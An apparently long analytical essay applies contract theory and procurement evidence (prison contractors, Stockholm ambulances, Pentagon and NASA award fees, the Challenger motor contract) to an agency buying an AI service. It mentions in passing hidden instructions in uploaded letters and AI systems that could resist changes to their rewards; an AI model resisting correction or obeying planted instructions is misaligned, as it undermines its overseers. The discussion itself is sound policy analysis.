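When the damage is 20 cents, the contractor is both cheaper and better. When it is 80 cents, the contractor leaves quality lower than it started, and in-house supply produces about three times as much surplus. In-house supply produces more surplus once the damage exceeds about 63 cents. That threshold would be 43 cents if no improvements were possible, and 33 cents if the employee were irreplaceable (λ = 1).

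These numbers illustrate the general conditions that Hart and colleagues derive. In-house supply is clearly better when the damage from cutting costs is nearly as large as the saving and either quality improvements matter little or employees have almost as strong a reason as a contractor to make them. A contractor is clearly better when cost cutting does little damage. It is also better when there is little scope for cutting costs and employees have weak incentives.

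Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never destroys more value than it saves, though they note that undertrained prison guards could be an exception. Exceptions may be common in AI safety, where a seller could save $50,000 by skipping a round of tests and expose its customer to losses of millions. That would strengthen the case for in-house supply. Hart and colleagues also model the contractor as one person who owns and runs the business. In a large company, the owners and managers can still share the savings from a harmful cut, but it is less clear who would gain from an improvement.

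Their main application was prisons. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons. These included detailed rules on matters such as meals, but on physical force they required little more than that staff use it only when justified and as a last resort. The contractor Esmor won the contract for an immigration detention centre in New Jersey partly by assuming lower wages than its competitor. The contract specified what types of workers to hire, but Esmor found it could comply by hiring former warehouse guards. In June 1995 the detainees rioted and the guards ran away. Poor drafting was only partly to blame, because Esmor also broke explicit terms on training and the government did not enforce them.

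### Buying an AI service or running a model

An agency that buys a hosted AI service is in much the same position as the government was with Esmor. Unless the contract forbids it, the seller can move the agency's requests to a cheaper model, shorten its tests or put less experienced engineers on the account. The agency could instead download a model with published parameters and run it on its own servers. The agency would then decide when to update the system and how much to test it.

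If the benefits agency ran the system itself, it could also shut it down as soon as it suspected a problem. Hart and colleagues point out that a government can dismiss a general whom it suspects of treason, but with a private army it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, which might be too late. The agency would face the same delay with a seller, unless the contract let it suspend the service without proving fault.

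However, running a model in-house gives the agency no control over how the developer trained it, and moving a misaligned model to the agency's servers does not fix the misalignment. Public engineers may also be slower to find improvements. Hart and colleagues favour private suppliers for weapons because innovation matters so much there, but their argument assumes that the buyer can specify how a weapon must perform. AI systems improve at least as quickly as weapons, but their safety is about as hard to specify as the conduct of prison guards. The theory therefore offers reasons for both choices, and the decision depends on how much damage the seller's likely cost-cutting would do.

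The agency could also split the control rights, letting the seller run the system but requiring the agency's approval for every change. The two sides would then bargain over the saving minus the damage, and the seller would receive half of what was left. In the numerical example, this yields a surplus of 0.78 when the damage is 80 cents, which is better than either a free contractor or an employee. When the damage is 20 cents, it yields 1.23, slightly less than leaving the contractor alone. Requiring approval is better than leaving the contractor alone once the damage exceeds a third of the saving. But the calculation assumes that the agency can see each change and judge its effects, and a veto would be of little use if the seller could make changes without the agency knowing.

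### Ambulances in Stockholm

If Hart and colleagues are right, private firms should do well on whatever a contract covers and may do badly on the rest. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, tested this on ambulances in Stockholm County, where private firms worked alongside a public company. The private firms won five-year contracts at auction and received a yearly payment that was almost entirely fixed. The county could fine them if a crew took more than 90 seconds to set off for an emergency, or if an ambulance was out of service or lacked a specialist nurse. The fines did not depend on what happened to the patients, and under the contracts awarded in 2011 they could not exceed 3 percent of the contract's value.

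Patients could not choose their ambulance, and dispatchers generally sent the nearest free one, whoever owned it. People in the suburbs were more likely to get a private ambulance and differed from people in the city centre, so Knutsson and Tyrefors compared patients whose calls were equally urgent and came from the same small area, about 190 by 140 metres. Within an area, who owned the ambulance depended largely on which crews were busy. The data cover about 1.1 million calls between 2009 and 2016. The researchers checked 36 characteristics that the ambulance could not have affected, such as age and earlier diagnoses, and found significant differences in two, about as many as chance would produce.

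| Outcome | In the contract? | Private ambulances compared with public ones |
|---|---|---|
| Time to set off | Yes, with fines | 8 seconds (about 8 percent) faster |
| Time to reach the patient | Monitored, without fines | 61 seconds faster |
| Patient left at home | No | 3.2 percentage points more often (public: about 10 percent) |
| Patient admitted to hospital within a day | No | 1.2 points less often |
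| Patient dead within a day | No | 0.1 points more often |
| Patient dead within three years | No | 0.42 points more often (average: 31 percent) |

The last row means that a patient's risk of dying within three years was 1.4 percent higher if a private ambulance came. Private ambulances served about 100,000 patients a year, so this amounts to about 420 additional deaths for each year of the contracts. The private firms cost about 94 euros per ambulance-hour and the public company about 117, so using the private firms saved the county up to 6.2 million euros a year. Knutsson and Tyrefors valued the lost years of life at 10 million euros a year on their most cautious assumptions.

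The deaths seem to have come mainly from decisions about whom to take to hospital. Private crews chose vague diagnoses such as "general other" more often and recorded fewer cases of heart disease and stroke. Their ability to recognise cardiac arrest, which is hard to miss, was no different. The hospital figures suggest that about a third of the additional patients they left at home were ill enough to be admitted.

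The firms gained nothing directly by leaving people at home, since the county did not pay them per trip. Knutsson and Tyrefors point to staffing instead. About 21 percent of employees left the private firms each year, compared with 13 percent at the public company. Private staff worked at least 17 percent more hours for about 10 percent more pay, and there are signs that they had received less training on the job. The contract required a specialist nurse in each ambulance but did not require that the nurse be experienced or well rested.

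The study gives strong evidence that sending a private ambulance raised the risk of death, but weaker evidence about why, because the staffing comparisons are only descriptive. It compares one public company with two or three private firms, so some of the difference could come from those particular firms rather than from private ownership. It also does not show that fines for slow departures drew effort away from diagnosis, an effect the multitasking problem would suggest. Even without the fines, a fixed payment gave the firms a reason to save on staff.

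The benefits agency's case is fairly similar. Like an ambulance crew, an AI agent makes quick decisions with little supervision, and nobody may discover a mistake for months. The agency measures speed, and it could require the seller to employ a security specialist without learning whether that person had enough time to do the job well.

### Why nursing homes turned out differently

Another Swedish study reached nearly the opposite result. *Privatization and Quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2014) examined 276 municipalities between 1990 and 2009, 85 of which opened their nursing homes to private bidders in that period. The contracts did not mention mortality. A single home has too few residents for its death rate to be a reliable measure, and paying for survival would have given homes a reason to avoid frail applicants.

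The researchers compared the change in deaths among people aged 70 and over with the change among people aged 60 to 69 in the same municipality, few of whom live in nursing homes. They then compared that difference with the one in municipalities that had not opened to private bidders. This removes local shocks that affect both age groups equally, such as a budget crisis. After a municipality opened up, mortality among the older group and the cost per resident each fell by 1.7 percent. The design is weaker than the one in Stockholm because municipalities chose whether and when to open up, though the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

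The two studies measure different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. Knutsson and Tyrefors compare private providers with a public one in the same market. Bergman and colleagues measure the effect of opening the market, including any improvement in the public homes that now faced competition. Private firms ran only about 10 percent of Swedish nursing homes in 2008, so they seem unlikely to have lowered mortality across whole municipalities on their own. Competition could have improved care everywhere even if private homes were no better than public ones.

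Knutsson and Tyrefors suggest that the difference may arise because ambulance patients cannot choose their provider. This explanation is weaker than it seems, because only seven municipalities had introduced user choice in elderly care by the end of the study period. In most places officials chose the provider, as they did in Stockholm.

However, officials had more freedom in choosing nursing homes. Bergman and colleagues note that until 2008 Swedish law was fairly liberal about how buyers selected a winner, and that the market was growing quickly. A firm with a bad reputation therefore had a lot of future business to lose. Contracts lasted about four years, and the municipality could usually extend them. The Stockholm ambulance auctions went to the lowest bidder until 2011, when quality began to count for 25 percent of a bid. The county held only one auction during the years studied.

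The type of work may also matter. In Hart and colleagues' terms, saving on staff probably does more damage in an ambulance, where one misjudgment can kill, than in a home where several people see the same resident every day. No study has tested this explanation against the others.

Bergman and colleagues also describe evidence from British hospitals, which competed at negotiated prices between 1991 and 1997. Carol Propper and her co-authors found that this competition shortened waiting times, which the health service measured, but lowered quality that it did not measure or publish. By contrast, most studies of hospitals with regulated prices find that competition improves quality. An agency could likewise fix its price and choose among sellers on quality alone, but the sellers would then compete only on the kinds of quality the agency could judge before signing.

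### Leaving terms open on purpose

*Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1998) argues that when some aspects of performance cannot be verified, it is often best to leave other aspects unspecified, even if a court could verify them. The economist Rasmusen explains that a party the other side could otherwise exploit can use the missing term as a threat.

Suppose the benefits agency may want to send the AI agent another 50,000 claims halfway through the year, and the seller would earn $1 million for processing them. Testing the system properly beforehand costs the seller $400,000. The agency can tell whether the seller has tested it but cannot prove it. If the contract commits the agency to sending the claims, the seller earns the $1 million either way and does better by skipping the tests. If the contract lets the agency decide, and the agency sends the claims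 only when the seller has tested, the seller earns $600,000 by testing and nothing otherwise.

The threat works only if the agency would really prefer to keep the claims away from an untested system. The agency could also withhold work for unrelated reasons, such as a budget cut, and a sensible seller will charge for that risk. The contract in this example leaves the buyer's obligation open, whereas Esmor's left the contractor's obligations open, which let the contractor save money in ways that harmed the detainees.

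Contracts can also be vague because precision is expensive. Corrao and colleagues distinguish the cost of drafting terms before the work starts from the cost of proving a breach afterwards. In their model, the buyer can punish the seller only if there is evidence that could not exist had the seller kept its promise. The seller therefore does the least it can without leaving such evidence. In this model, "best efforts" means the least effort that a court could not distinguish from the best.

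They find that drafting costs, however small, make it optimal to specify only a limited number of performance levels. Suppose the buyer adds a new level midway between two existing ones. Halving the distance between those two reduces the gain from the new level to about an eighth, but reduces the cost of drafting it only to about a quarter, so at some point a further distinction is not worth drafting. The cost of proof alone works like an additional production cost. It changes how much effort the buyer should ask for, but fine distinctions are still worth making.

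For a simple purchase they calculate the best number of levels, which lies within one of

1 + β² / (12ακ)

Here β is how fast the cost of effort rises, α is how much sellers differ in productivity, and κ is the cost of drafting one distinction. If α and β are 1, κ is 1/32, proof costs nothing and each unit of effort is worth 1 to the buyer, the best contract has four levels of effort: 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. It pays 0, 0.19, 0.44 and 0.75 for them. If effort became twice as valuable to the buyer, the payments would rise but there would still be four levels. This may be why contracts worth billions can be as vague as small ones. Halving the drafting cost would raise the number of levels to six or seven.

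US food regulators use such levels for salmonella, sorting poultry plants into three categories by whether the share of contaminated samples is below half the legal limit, between half and the full limit, or above it. The benefits agency could similarly define three or four levels of security testing, and it could lower its drafting costs by borrowing definitions from a published standard. It should expect the seller to do only the minimum each level requires.

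The model leaves out some of the agency's worst problems. It assumes the buyer can impose a fine large enough to deter any breach it can prove, and that effort has only one dimension, so a seller cannot neglect one task to do well at another. It also assumes the parties know in advance everything the seller might do. Better drafting can sharpen the distinctions the parties have thought of, but it would not have helped the power plant with its ash.

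### What carries over from reward functions

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a model's reward function to an incomplete contract, and their central argument is about how people fill the gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for every box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract never mentions vases, because breaking it could lead to a bill, a lost job or a bad reputation, and because most people would feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

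Law and custom thus add implied terms to the worker's contract but not to the robot's reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count that against taking them. Designers could not program in a list of norms instead, because the right action depends on the circumstances. For example, nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held urgent medical supplies. A complete list would be as impossible to write as a complete contract.

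Like a mover, an AI seller can lose lawsuits and customers if it ignores a contract's implied terms, so the agency does not have to list every harm to avoid. Implied terms depend on shared expectations, though. A mover clearly should not break a vase, but it is much less clear how many kinds of hidden instruction a reasonable seller should test for. Until courts or industry custom settle such questions, the agency is safer writing down the requirements it cares about most. Implied terms also bind only the firm, not the model.

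Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on the economists' idea of selling a business to the person who runs it, who then bears all the consequences of decisions the contract doesn't cover. For an AI model, this would mean basing reward on much broader results than the task itself. A system that tags photographs might lose reward when its mistakes offend users or bring bad publicity. The idea is harder to apply to the benefits agency, whose seller would have to bear the full cost of every wrong decision. The agency cannot sell its legal duties, and few firms could pay for the worst outcomes.

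Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's point about renegotiation applies more directly to firms than to models. The first contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the next one. If someone discovers a new kind of attack during the contract and the agency has come to depend on the system, the seller can charge a high price for the fix. The agency can protect itself by agreeing on rates for later safety work before it signs. A developer who finds a mistake in a reward function can usually correct it without the model's consent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect a comparable problem only with AI systems that can resist changes to their rewards.

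The parties can also plan for someone to fill in the contract's gaps later, when more is known. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield envision courts and other outside adjudicators doing this. Under an award fee, the buyer's own officials do a similar job.

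## Have award fees based on judgment bought better performance?

A board of officials can consider things that aren't in the contract. Suppose the benefits agency learns in May that its seller ignored a warning about hidden instructions in uploaded letters. A formula based on speed and audited accuracy would leave the fee unchanged, but a board could reduce it. Private firms rely on judgment for similar reasons. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) describes how Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profits from repairs, and dropped the plan in 1992 after mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need. Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment, also paid by measured output, but in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on managers' opinion of qualities such as cooperation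 and dependability.

### From pool to payment

In an award-fee contract, the buyer divides a pool of money among evaluation periods. The agency might split its $2 million evenly between two half-year periods. A written plan lists the criteria and their weights. Officials can change both from one period to the next, so the agency could add a criterion when a new kind of attack appears. The board recommends a score, and the deciding official sets it. The seller can then appeal, but the appeal goes to the same official.

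Plans usually sort scores into rating bands. The bands below applied to the contracts examined in *NASA's Use of Award-Fee Contracts* (2013), an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General. The last column applies them to one of the benefits agency's half-year periods.

| Rating | Score | Performance | Fee from $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 91–100 | Under cost, on or ahead of schedule, outstanding technical work | $910,000 to $1 million |
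| Very good | 81–90 | Very effective, only minor deficiencies | $810,000 to $900,000 |
| Good | 71–80 | Effective, deficiencies with little identifiable effect | $710,000 to $800,000 |
| Satisfactory | 61–70 | Meets or slightly exceeds minimum standards | $610,000 to $700,000 |
| Poor or unsatisfactory | Below 61 | Misses minimum standards in at least one area | Nothing |

Each point is worth $10,000, except that a drop from 61 to 60 costs the seller $610,000. Evaluations are also expensive. NASA estimated in 2001 that each one cost it $38,700 in staff time, or about $50,000 in 2013 money. At that price, two evaluations a year would cost the benefits agency 5 percent of its pool.

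### When a seller can trust the buyer's judgment

Agencies use judgment to set award fees because a seller may be unable to prove that its safety work was excellent. The agency could therefore call excellent work mediocre and keep the money, and a seller who expects this will not do the work. Baker and colleagues model the fee as a promise that no court enforces. In their model, the buyer keeps the promise only because the seller will never trust the buyer again if it is broken.

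Let b be the fee the seller has earned and r the buyer's discount rate, the yearly return it demands for waiting. Let V be what a trusting relationship is worth to the buyer each year, over and above its next-best arrangement. Breaking the promise saves b once. Keeping it preserves V every year from next year on, which is worth V/r today. The buyer pays if

**V/r ≥ b, or V ≥ r·b**

At a discount rate of 5 percent, the agency would keep a promise to pay $2 million if the relationship was worth at least $100,000 a year to it. This assumes that the relationship could go on forever. If it has a chance q of ending each year, because of a budget cut or a new competition, r becomes (0.05 + q)/(1 − q). With q at 25 percent, r is 0.40 and the relationship must be worth $800,000 a year. Judging and paying every six months reduces this to about $370,000, because the agency never owes more than $1 million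 at a time. If both sides know which year is the last, the agency has nothing to lose by breaking its promise that year, unless other sellers are watching.

The promise can also fail abruptly, because a smaller fee draws less effort, which makes the relationship worth less. In a numerical example by Baker and colleagues, a firm with a discount rate of 5 percent can credibly promise the ideal bonus. At 7 percent it can promise only 89 percent of that bonus, and at 10 percent it cannot credibly promise any.

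Good formulas can also undermine the seller's trust in the agency. Suppose the award-fee contract is worth $3 million a year to the agency, and a contract based purely on measurements would be worth $1.5 million. The difference of $1.5 million is well above the required $800,000. If better measures of the same work raise the value of the purely measured contract to $2.5 million, the difference falls to $500,000, and the seller can trust the agency to pay a fee of at most $1.25 million. Baker and colleagues show that if the formula is good enough, the seller can't trust the agency to pay any bonus based on judgment.

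The opposite happens when the available measure is too crude to support a contract on its own. Adding it makes the relationship more valuable, but a buyer who breaks its word still can't rely on the measure alone. The seller can therefore trust the buyer to judge a larger fee fairly. Measures of AI safety are probably closer to this second case, which would mean that a rough safety measure and a board's judgment support each other.

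*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) shows that when the seller's effort is hidden and no court enforces the buyer's promise, the best contracts use just two levels of pay. The seller can trust the buyer to pay only a limited amount, so the buyer does best to make all of it depend on a single threshold. On this reasoning, the agency should pay $1 million or nothing for each half-year instead of spreading the money over five ratings.

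### Why evaluators tend to be generous

In these models, the danger is that the buyer pays too little. US officials have more often paid too much, and a likely reason is that they do not keep the money they withhold.

A buyer who keeps whatever it withholds has a motive to understate the quality of the work. Lang (2023) explains that earlier studies found subjective evaluation could not motivate workers unless the contract sent some payments to a third party. The buyer then gains less, or nothing, from an unfair report. Federal contracts can come close to this arrangement. According to GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009), fee that the contractor does not earn may return to the programme or to the Treasury for use elsewhere.

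When an official gives a harsh rating, the withheld money goes to the Treasury, so the official has no financial reason to cheat the contractor or to be strict. A low score can lead to an appeal and strains relations with a firm the official has to work with every week. On major weapons programmes, the rating board generally consists of people from the programme office, so a low score also reflects badly on their own project.

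GAO cited earlier research which found that many board members and deciding officials started with the full fee and subtracted for specific failures, instead of starting at zero and adding for what the contractor had done well. This habit would be especially damaging for a fee meant to reward AI safety. Serious failures are rare, so a board that subtracts only for known failures will usually award the full fee.

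Some bunching of scores would be reasonable even from conscientious evaluators. MacLeod (2003), *Optimal contracting with subjective evaluation*, found that the best contract varies pay less when pay depends on subjective evaluation than when it depends on provable measures. Similar payments to different contractors are therefore weak evidence that a board is failing, unless the contractors' results differ greatly.

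### Ninety percent of the fee

The main evidence on how officials used award fees is GAO's 2005 study. GAO sampled 93 of the 597 defence contracts with award or incentive fees that were active between 1999 and 2003. Of the 93, 66 had award fees, and GAO obtained payment records for 63 of those. From these records, it estimated that the median award-fee contract had paid 90 percent of the fee available so far, and that the Pentagon had paid about $8 billion in award fees across all 597 contracts.

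In the median evaluation period, contractors received 93 percent of the available fee. They received 70 percent or less in only 9 percent of periods, and nothing in 1 percent. If the benefits agency awarded fees in the same way, its seller would get more than $700,000 of each $1 million in about nine periods out of ten, so the first $700,000 would work much like a fixed payment.

Some of this generosity was defensible. About half of the contracts reimbursed the contractor's costs and added an award fee, and an estimated 60 percent of those had no other fee. Under those contracts, a contractor who did adequate work but received no award would have made no profit. The Pentagon told GAO that paying part of the fee for satisfactory work was fair. That argument doesn't apply to fixed-price contracts, which already include a normal profit, yet six of the eight in the sample paid at least half of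 the award fee for satisfactory performance. It wouldn't apply to the benefits agency's contract either, because the $18 million is a fixed price.

Many of the criteria also had little to do with results. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award-fee money, or $28 million, depended on management, including how responsive the contractor was to its government customers and whether its data arrived on time. An AI seller could score well on criteria like these by answering messages promptly.

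GAO set the fees on four large development programmes against what had happened to their cost and schedule.

| Programme | Rise in development cost | Delay | Award fee paid to main contractor | Share of available fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | $3.7 billion (41%) | 33 months | $202.5 million | 85% |
| F/A-22 fighter | $10.2 billion (47%) | 27 months | $848.7 million | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | $10.1 billion (30%) | 11 months | $494.0 million | 100% |
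| Space-Based Infrared System High satellites | $3.7 billion (99.5%) | Over 12 months | $160.4 million | 74% |

The Comanche, a reconnaissance and attack helicopter, is the starkest case, because the Pentagon cancelled it in 2004. By then the programme was almost three years late, yet the Pentagon had paid the contractor 85 percent of the available fee. The Pentagon chose to cancel, and some of the cost growth may also have been its fault. Even so, a fee based on results would surely have fallen further below the median of 90 percent.

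The contractor for the Airborne Laser, an aircraft-mounted weapon meant to destroy missiles, initially received 95 percent of the available award fee despite cost increases and delays. In June 2002 the Missile Defense Agency rewrote the fee plan to focus on a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed that goal and received none of the $73.6 million available.

This was close to the two-level fee that Levin's theory recommends, and the payment followed the outcome, but the demonstration still did not happen on time. In May 2004 the Pentagon had also raised the contract's cost ceiling from about $2 billion to $3.6 billion and extended the work by more than three years. The extra $1.6 billion was over twenty times the lost fee. Most of it would presumably cover costs rather than profit, but a contractor could reasonably conclude that continuing the programme mattered more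 than earning the award.

### Second chances

When a contractor lost part of a fee, officials often moved the unearned money into a later evaluation period, a practice called rollover, so the contractor could try again to earn it. GAO estimated that officials used rollover on 52 percent of the Pentagon's award-fee contracts, and that contractors got at least a second chance at $669 million.

Suppose the benefits agency withholds $200,000 of its seller's fee in the spring. In periods with rollover, the Pentagon offered an average of 86 percent of the unearned fee again. If the benefits agency did the same and the seller collected 93 percent of that second offer, the spring lapse would cost the seller only about $40,000. Officials defended rollover as leverage, and it does give the seller more to gain in the autumn. But a seller who expects a second chance has less reason to be careful in the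 spring, and might even leave a weakness unrepaired until the agency offered to pay for the repair.

The Pentagon restricted rollover in 2006 and 2007. In *Federal Contracting*, GAO's testimony to the Senate, Hutton (2009) reported that only 4 percent of the sampled defence programmes still used it. GAO expected the change to save more than $450 million on eight programmes by October 2010. That figure is money not paid to contractors and does not show that they performed better.

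The same review covered 100 contracts at the five departments and agencies responsible for over 95 percent of federal spending on award-fee contracts. Practice outside the Pentagon was often looser. An office at the Department of Energy could pay up to 84 percent of the fee for work that did not meet its expectations. A Medicare claims contract allowed up to 49 percent for unsatisfactory work. At the Department of Homeland Security, evaluators called a contractor's communication egregious but still gave the contractor the minimum score that earned a fee, because paying nothing would have ignored its performance in other areas. The department withheld the fee in later periods, when the contractor failed to respond to the problems the department had identified.

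In October 2009 federal rules banned rollover for all agencies. NASA's guidance had already banned it, but GAO found in 2007 that the agency did not always follow its guidance and that some fees had little connection to programme results. NASA also had a contract clause with a similar effect. When a contractor delivers a product such as a satellite instrument, NASA scores the contractor during the work and makes interim payments, but a final evaluation of the product overrides all the earlier scores. The contractor may then have to return money it has already received, or may gain money it had earlier failed to earn.

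The NASA Office of Inspector General examined the award fees Aerojet earned for building a weather instrument under a contract awarded at $78.6 million. Aerojet's interim scores averaged 84 percent, after cost growth, late milestones and two periods or events that earned nothing. After the instrument worked flawlessly in orbit, NASA raised the final score to 95 percent and applied it to the whole award-fee pool, which added about $835,000 to what Aerojet had earned in the interim evaluations. The evaluators also gave the company credit for replacing its management team.

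NASA argued that this was not rollover, because a contractor earns nothing until the final evaluation. The inspector general replied that, rollover or not, the clause gave contractors a second chance at money NASA had already judged they didn't deserve. The auditors also found that only one of the contracts with this clause had criteria specific to the final evaluation, which decided the whole fee.

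NASA's approach has some merit for a satellite instrument, since months of good data from orbit are better evidence of its quality than a progress meeting. A quiet year is much weaker evidence of an AI agent's quality, because even a careless seller will often get through one without a disastrous error. A board that judges the whole year at its end might then forgive the seller for tests it skipped months earlier.

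The inspector general suggested, as one alternative, using the final evaluation only to lower scores after a catastrophic failure. An intercontinental ballistic missile programme in GAO's sample had a similar provision that let it recover fees if defects were discovered after payment. The benefits agency could use either rule without rewarding luck, and it could rule out second chances in its own fee plan.

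### Did the fees change anything?

GAO's findings do not prove that award fees had no effect. GAO had no comparison group of similar projects with fixed fees, and buyers tend to choose award fees for uncertain work, where overruns are likely anyway. It also blamed the Pentagon for starting programmes with immature technology and unrealistic estimates. The Comanche might have done even worse without the fee.

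Contractors would earn nearly all of a fee that worked perfectly, so a high payout isn't a bad sign in itself. The stronger evidence against these fees is that three of the four troubled programmes paid 85 percent or more of the fee, close to the median for all contracts. The satellite programme, whose development cost almost doubled, did pay noticeably less. Overall, though, payments tracked results poorly. A contractor who notices this has little reason to work harder for the fee, but the auditors did not test this inference about motives.

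The officials who ran the contracts disagreed. They believed award or incentive fees had improved performance on an estimated 77 percent of contracts. They said award fees drew more attention from the contractor's managers. They may have been right, since a board meeting every six months forces senior people to discuss problems. But officials would notice that attention whether or not the product improved. In 2009 officials at the five agencies could not tell GAO how much of a good result came from the fee and how much from the contractor's concern for its reputation.

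Better criteria did make scores more discriminating. After the Joint Strike Fighter programme adopted more specific criteria, its contractor scored consistently lower, and GAO estimated that this saved almost $29 million in under two years. The lower scores suggest that the earlier ones had been too generous, but they don't show whether the aircraft got better.

NASA tried to collect evidence by asking its contracting officers to explain how each award fee had motivated the contractor. The inspector general examined 245 of these explanations and found 143 inadequate. In one case, NASA had paid a fire-protection contractor the full $417,727 available for two periods in which nobody had evaluated its work.

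In GAO's 2005 sample, contractors overran the target price, or expected to, on 52 percent of the 27 contracts that had only formula-based incentive fees. One Navy transport ship was heading for an overrun of at least 139 percent. The formulas automatically cut the contractors' profits, so payment followed results more closely than it did under award fees. But the 52 percent figure is weak evidence of whether the fees motivated contractors, because if the targets had been fair forecasts, about half of the contracts would have overrun them even if the fees had changed nobody's behaviour.

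The Pentagon moved towards formulas anyway. Between 2005 and 2015, incentive-fee spending rose and award-fee spending fell, according to GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2017). The Pentagon expected to meet its cost goals on 15 of the 21 incentive-fee contracts and orders for which GAO could assess costs. Estimated costs were about 5 percent below target overall. In the nine award-fee contracts it reviewed, GAO found no rollover of unearned fees and no evidence of payment for unsatisfactory work.

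These results look much better than those from 2005, but the samples are not comparable. The 2017 sample was small, and GAO did not select it to represent all contracts. It included only work that began in 2011 or later and finished by 2015, which left out the long development programmes where the worst overruns occurred. Targets may also have become easier to meet. In two cases, contractors met their schedule and technical goals although the overall outcome was unsatisfactory or still undecided, so contractors could also be paid for the wrong thing under formulas.

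In 2015 the Pentagon stopped collecting twice-yearly data on large incentive contracts, partly because nobody used it. It introduced a new template in 2018 and by August 2022 had added a column for each contract's overall outcome. Those records could show whether contractors with better results receive higher fees. To learn whether the fees cause better results, the Pentagon would have to vary them among similar contracts for reasons unrelated to how difficult the work is.

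## What happened when contractors were paid or docked for safety?

In most award-fee contracts, safety is one criterion among many, if it appears at all, but a few buyers have tied payment to it directly. The best-documented case is NASA's contract for the space shuttle's solid rocket motors, because Congress and its auditors examined the terms after a motor failed in January 1986, destroying the shuttle Challenger and killing its crew of seven.

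### The rocket motor contract before Challenger

Morton Thiokol, then called Thiokol Chemical, won the competition to make the shuttle's solid rocket motors in 1973 and remained the only supplier. It worked under an award fee from 1980 to 1983, and NASA consistently rated it "Excellent-Plus" or "Superior", according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986). In July 1983 NASA replaced the award fee with a formula. GAO's *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988) sets out the formula's main terms for an order of 23 pairs of motors.

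| Event | Effect on Thiokol's fee |
|---|---|
| Costs come in below target | Thiokol keeps 60 percent of the saving |
| Costs exceed the target | Thiokol loses up to 40 percent of the overrun |
| Every motor flies successfully | Fee rises by 12.5 percent, paid in three instalments |
| A motor failure costs lives or the shuttle | Thiokol loses $10 million, if NASA can show that the design did not meet the specification |

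Just before the accident, Thiokol expected to finish about $18 million below target, or 3 percent of the contract's estimated cost. Its share of the savings would have been $10.8 million, slightly more than the penalty for losing a shuttle and its crew. For work up to the accident, NASA credited it with $6.9 million for savings and $2.4 million for successful flights. Some of the savings existed only because Thiokol had based its original price on inaccurate or outdated data. NASA's contracting officer put the overstatement at $2.2 million, and government auditors put it at $5.2 million.

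The penalty was also far too small to offset even a modest saving. Suppose Thiokol could save $1 million by dropping an inspection, but doing so would raise the chance of losing a shuttle by one percentage point. It would gain $600,000 for certain and add only $100,000 to its expected penalty. The penalty would have to exceed $60 million before the formula alone made the cut unprofitable.

The House committee concluded that NASA's contract incentives were based mostly on cost and schedule and did not adequately promote safety. It also found that NASA and Thiokol engineers had recognised the faulty joint in time to fix it, and that schedules and cost had taken priority over flight safety. But the committee did not show that the fee formula led Thiokol to delay the repair, and there is some evidence against it. Before the accident, NASA was already reimbursing Thiokol for redesigning the joint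 and paying it a fee for the work, so Thiokol was not saving its own money by leaving the joint alone.

The committee blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people at both organisations. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of a NASA centre's history, gives the managers' account that they had studied the joints and judged them not hazardous. If they sincerely believed this, a larger penalty would have changed little, because they would not have expected to pay it.

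Thiokol had a stronger financial reason to please its customer. When Challenger launched, the company was negotiating an order for another 120 to 180 motors, and a week earlier NASA had announced that it would look for a second supplier. Analysts put Thiokol's revenue from NASA at $300 million to $400 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast*. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned about the effect of cold on the seals. The House committee found that NASA managers' first reaction led Thiokol's management to discount those concerns. It is an inference that the pending order influenced anyone, but NASA's lawyers expected Thiokol to plead economic duress if the case went to court.

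### What the accident cost Thiokol

NASA considered three remedies. It could take the $10 million penalty that the contract set for the worst outcome, make Thiokol redesign the joint without a fee, or require the company to replace the destroyed hardware, possibly including the shuttle itself, at its own expense. All three required NASA to prove that the joint did not meet the specification, which would have been hard. NASA's lawyers thought they could prove this, but they expected Thiokol to reply that the temperature requirements were ambiguous, that NASA had flown the motor outside them, and that NASA had waived them by accepting the design.

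NASA settled in February 1987 because it was unsure of winning and feared that a long lawsuit would delay the space programme. Thiokol "voluntarily" gave up $10 million. In return, NASA agreed not to formally conclude that the company was responsible or liable. NASA officials told GAO that they had considered Thiokol culpable throughout the talks.

| | Before the accident | After the 1988 restructuring |
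|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | $594.1 million | $1,367 million |
| Maximum fee, after the $10 million cut | $84.4 million | $86 million |
| Maximum fee as a share of cost | 14.2 percent | 6.3 percent |

Thiokol's maximum fee therefore rose after the accident despite the penalty, but the amount of work had more than doubled, and the company earned no fee on the $505 million of redesign and recovery. The remaining new work carried a fee of up to about 11 percent. At that rate, the redesign and recovery would have earned Thiokol another $55 million, over five times the penalty. On the other hand, NASA reimbursed the full cost of correcting the defect, which was gentle treatment because Thiokol lost only its profit on repairing its own mistake.

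The $10 million was also small for Morton Thiokol, at about 0.4 percent of its 1988 sales, which GAO puts at $2.3 billion. Thiokol also agreed to pay 60 percent of a settlement with four of the astronauts' families, each of which received at least $750,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4 Challenger Families Get Settlement*.

### A supplier NASA could not replace

NASA had no other source of motors. It had planned to develop a second source in 1974 and again in 1978, but dropped the plans because of delays and tight budgets. GAO's *NASA's Procurement of Solid Rocket Booster Motors* (1986) explains that a sole supplier may have little incentive to find and correct safety and quality problems, and that the government lacks the leverage to insist on corrections.

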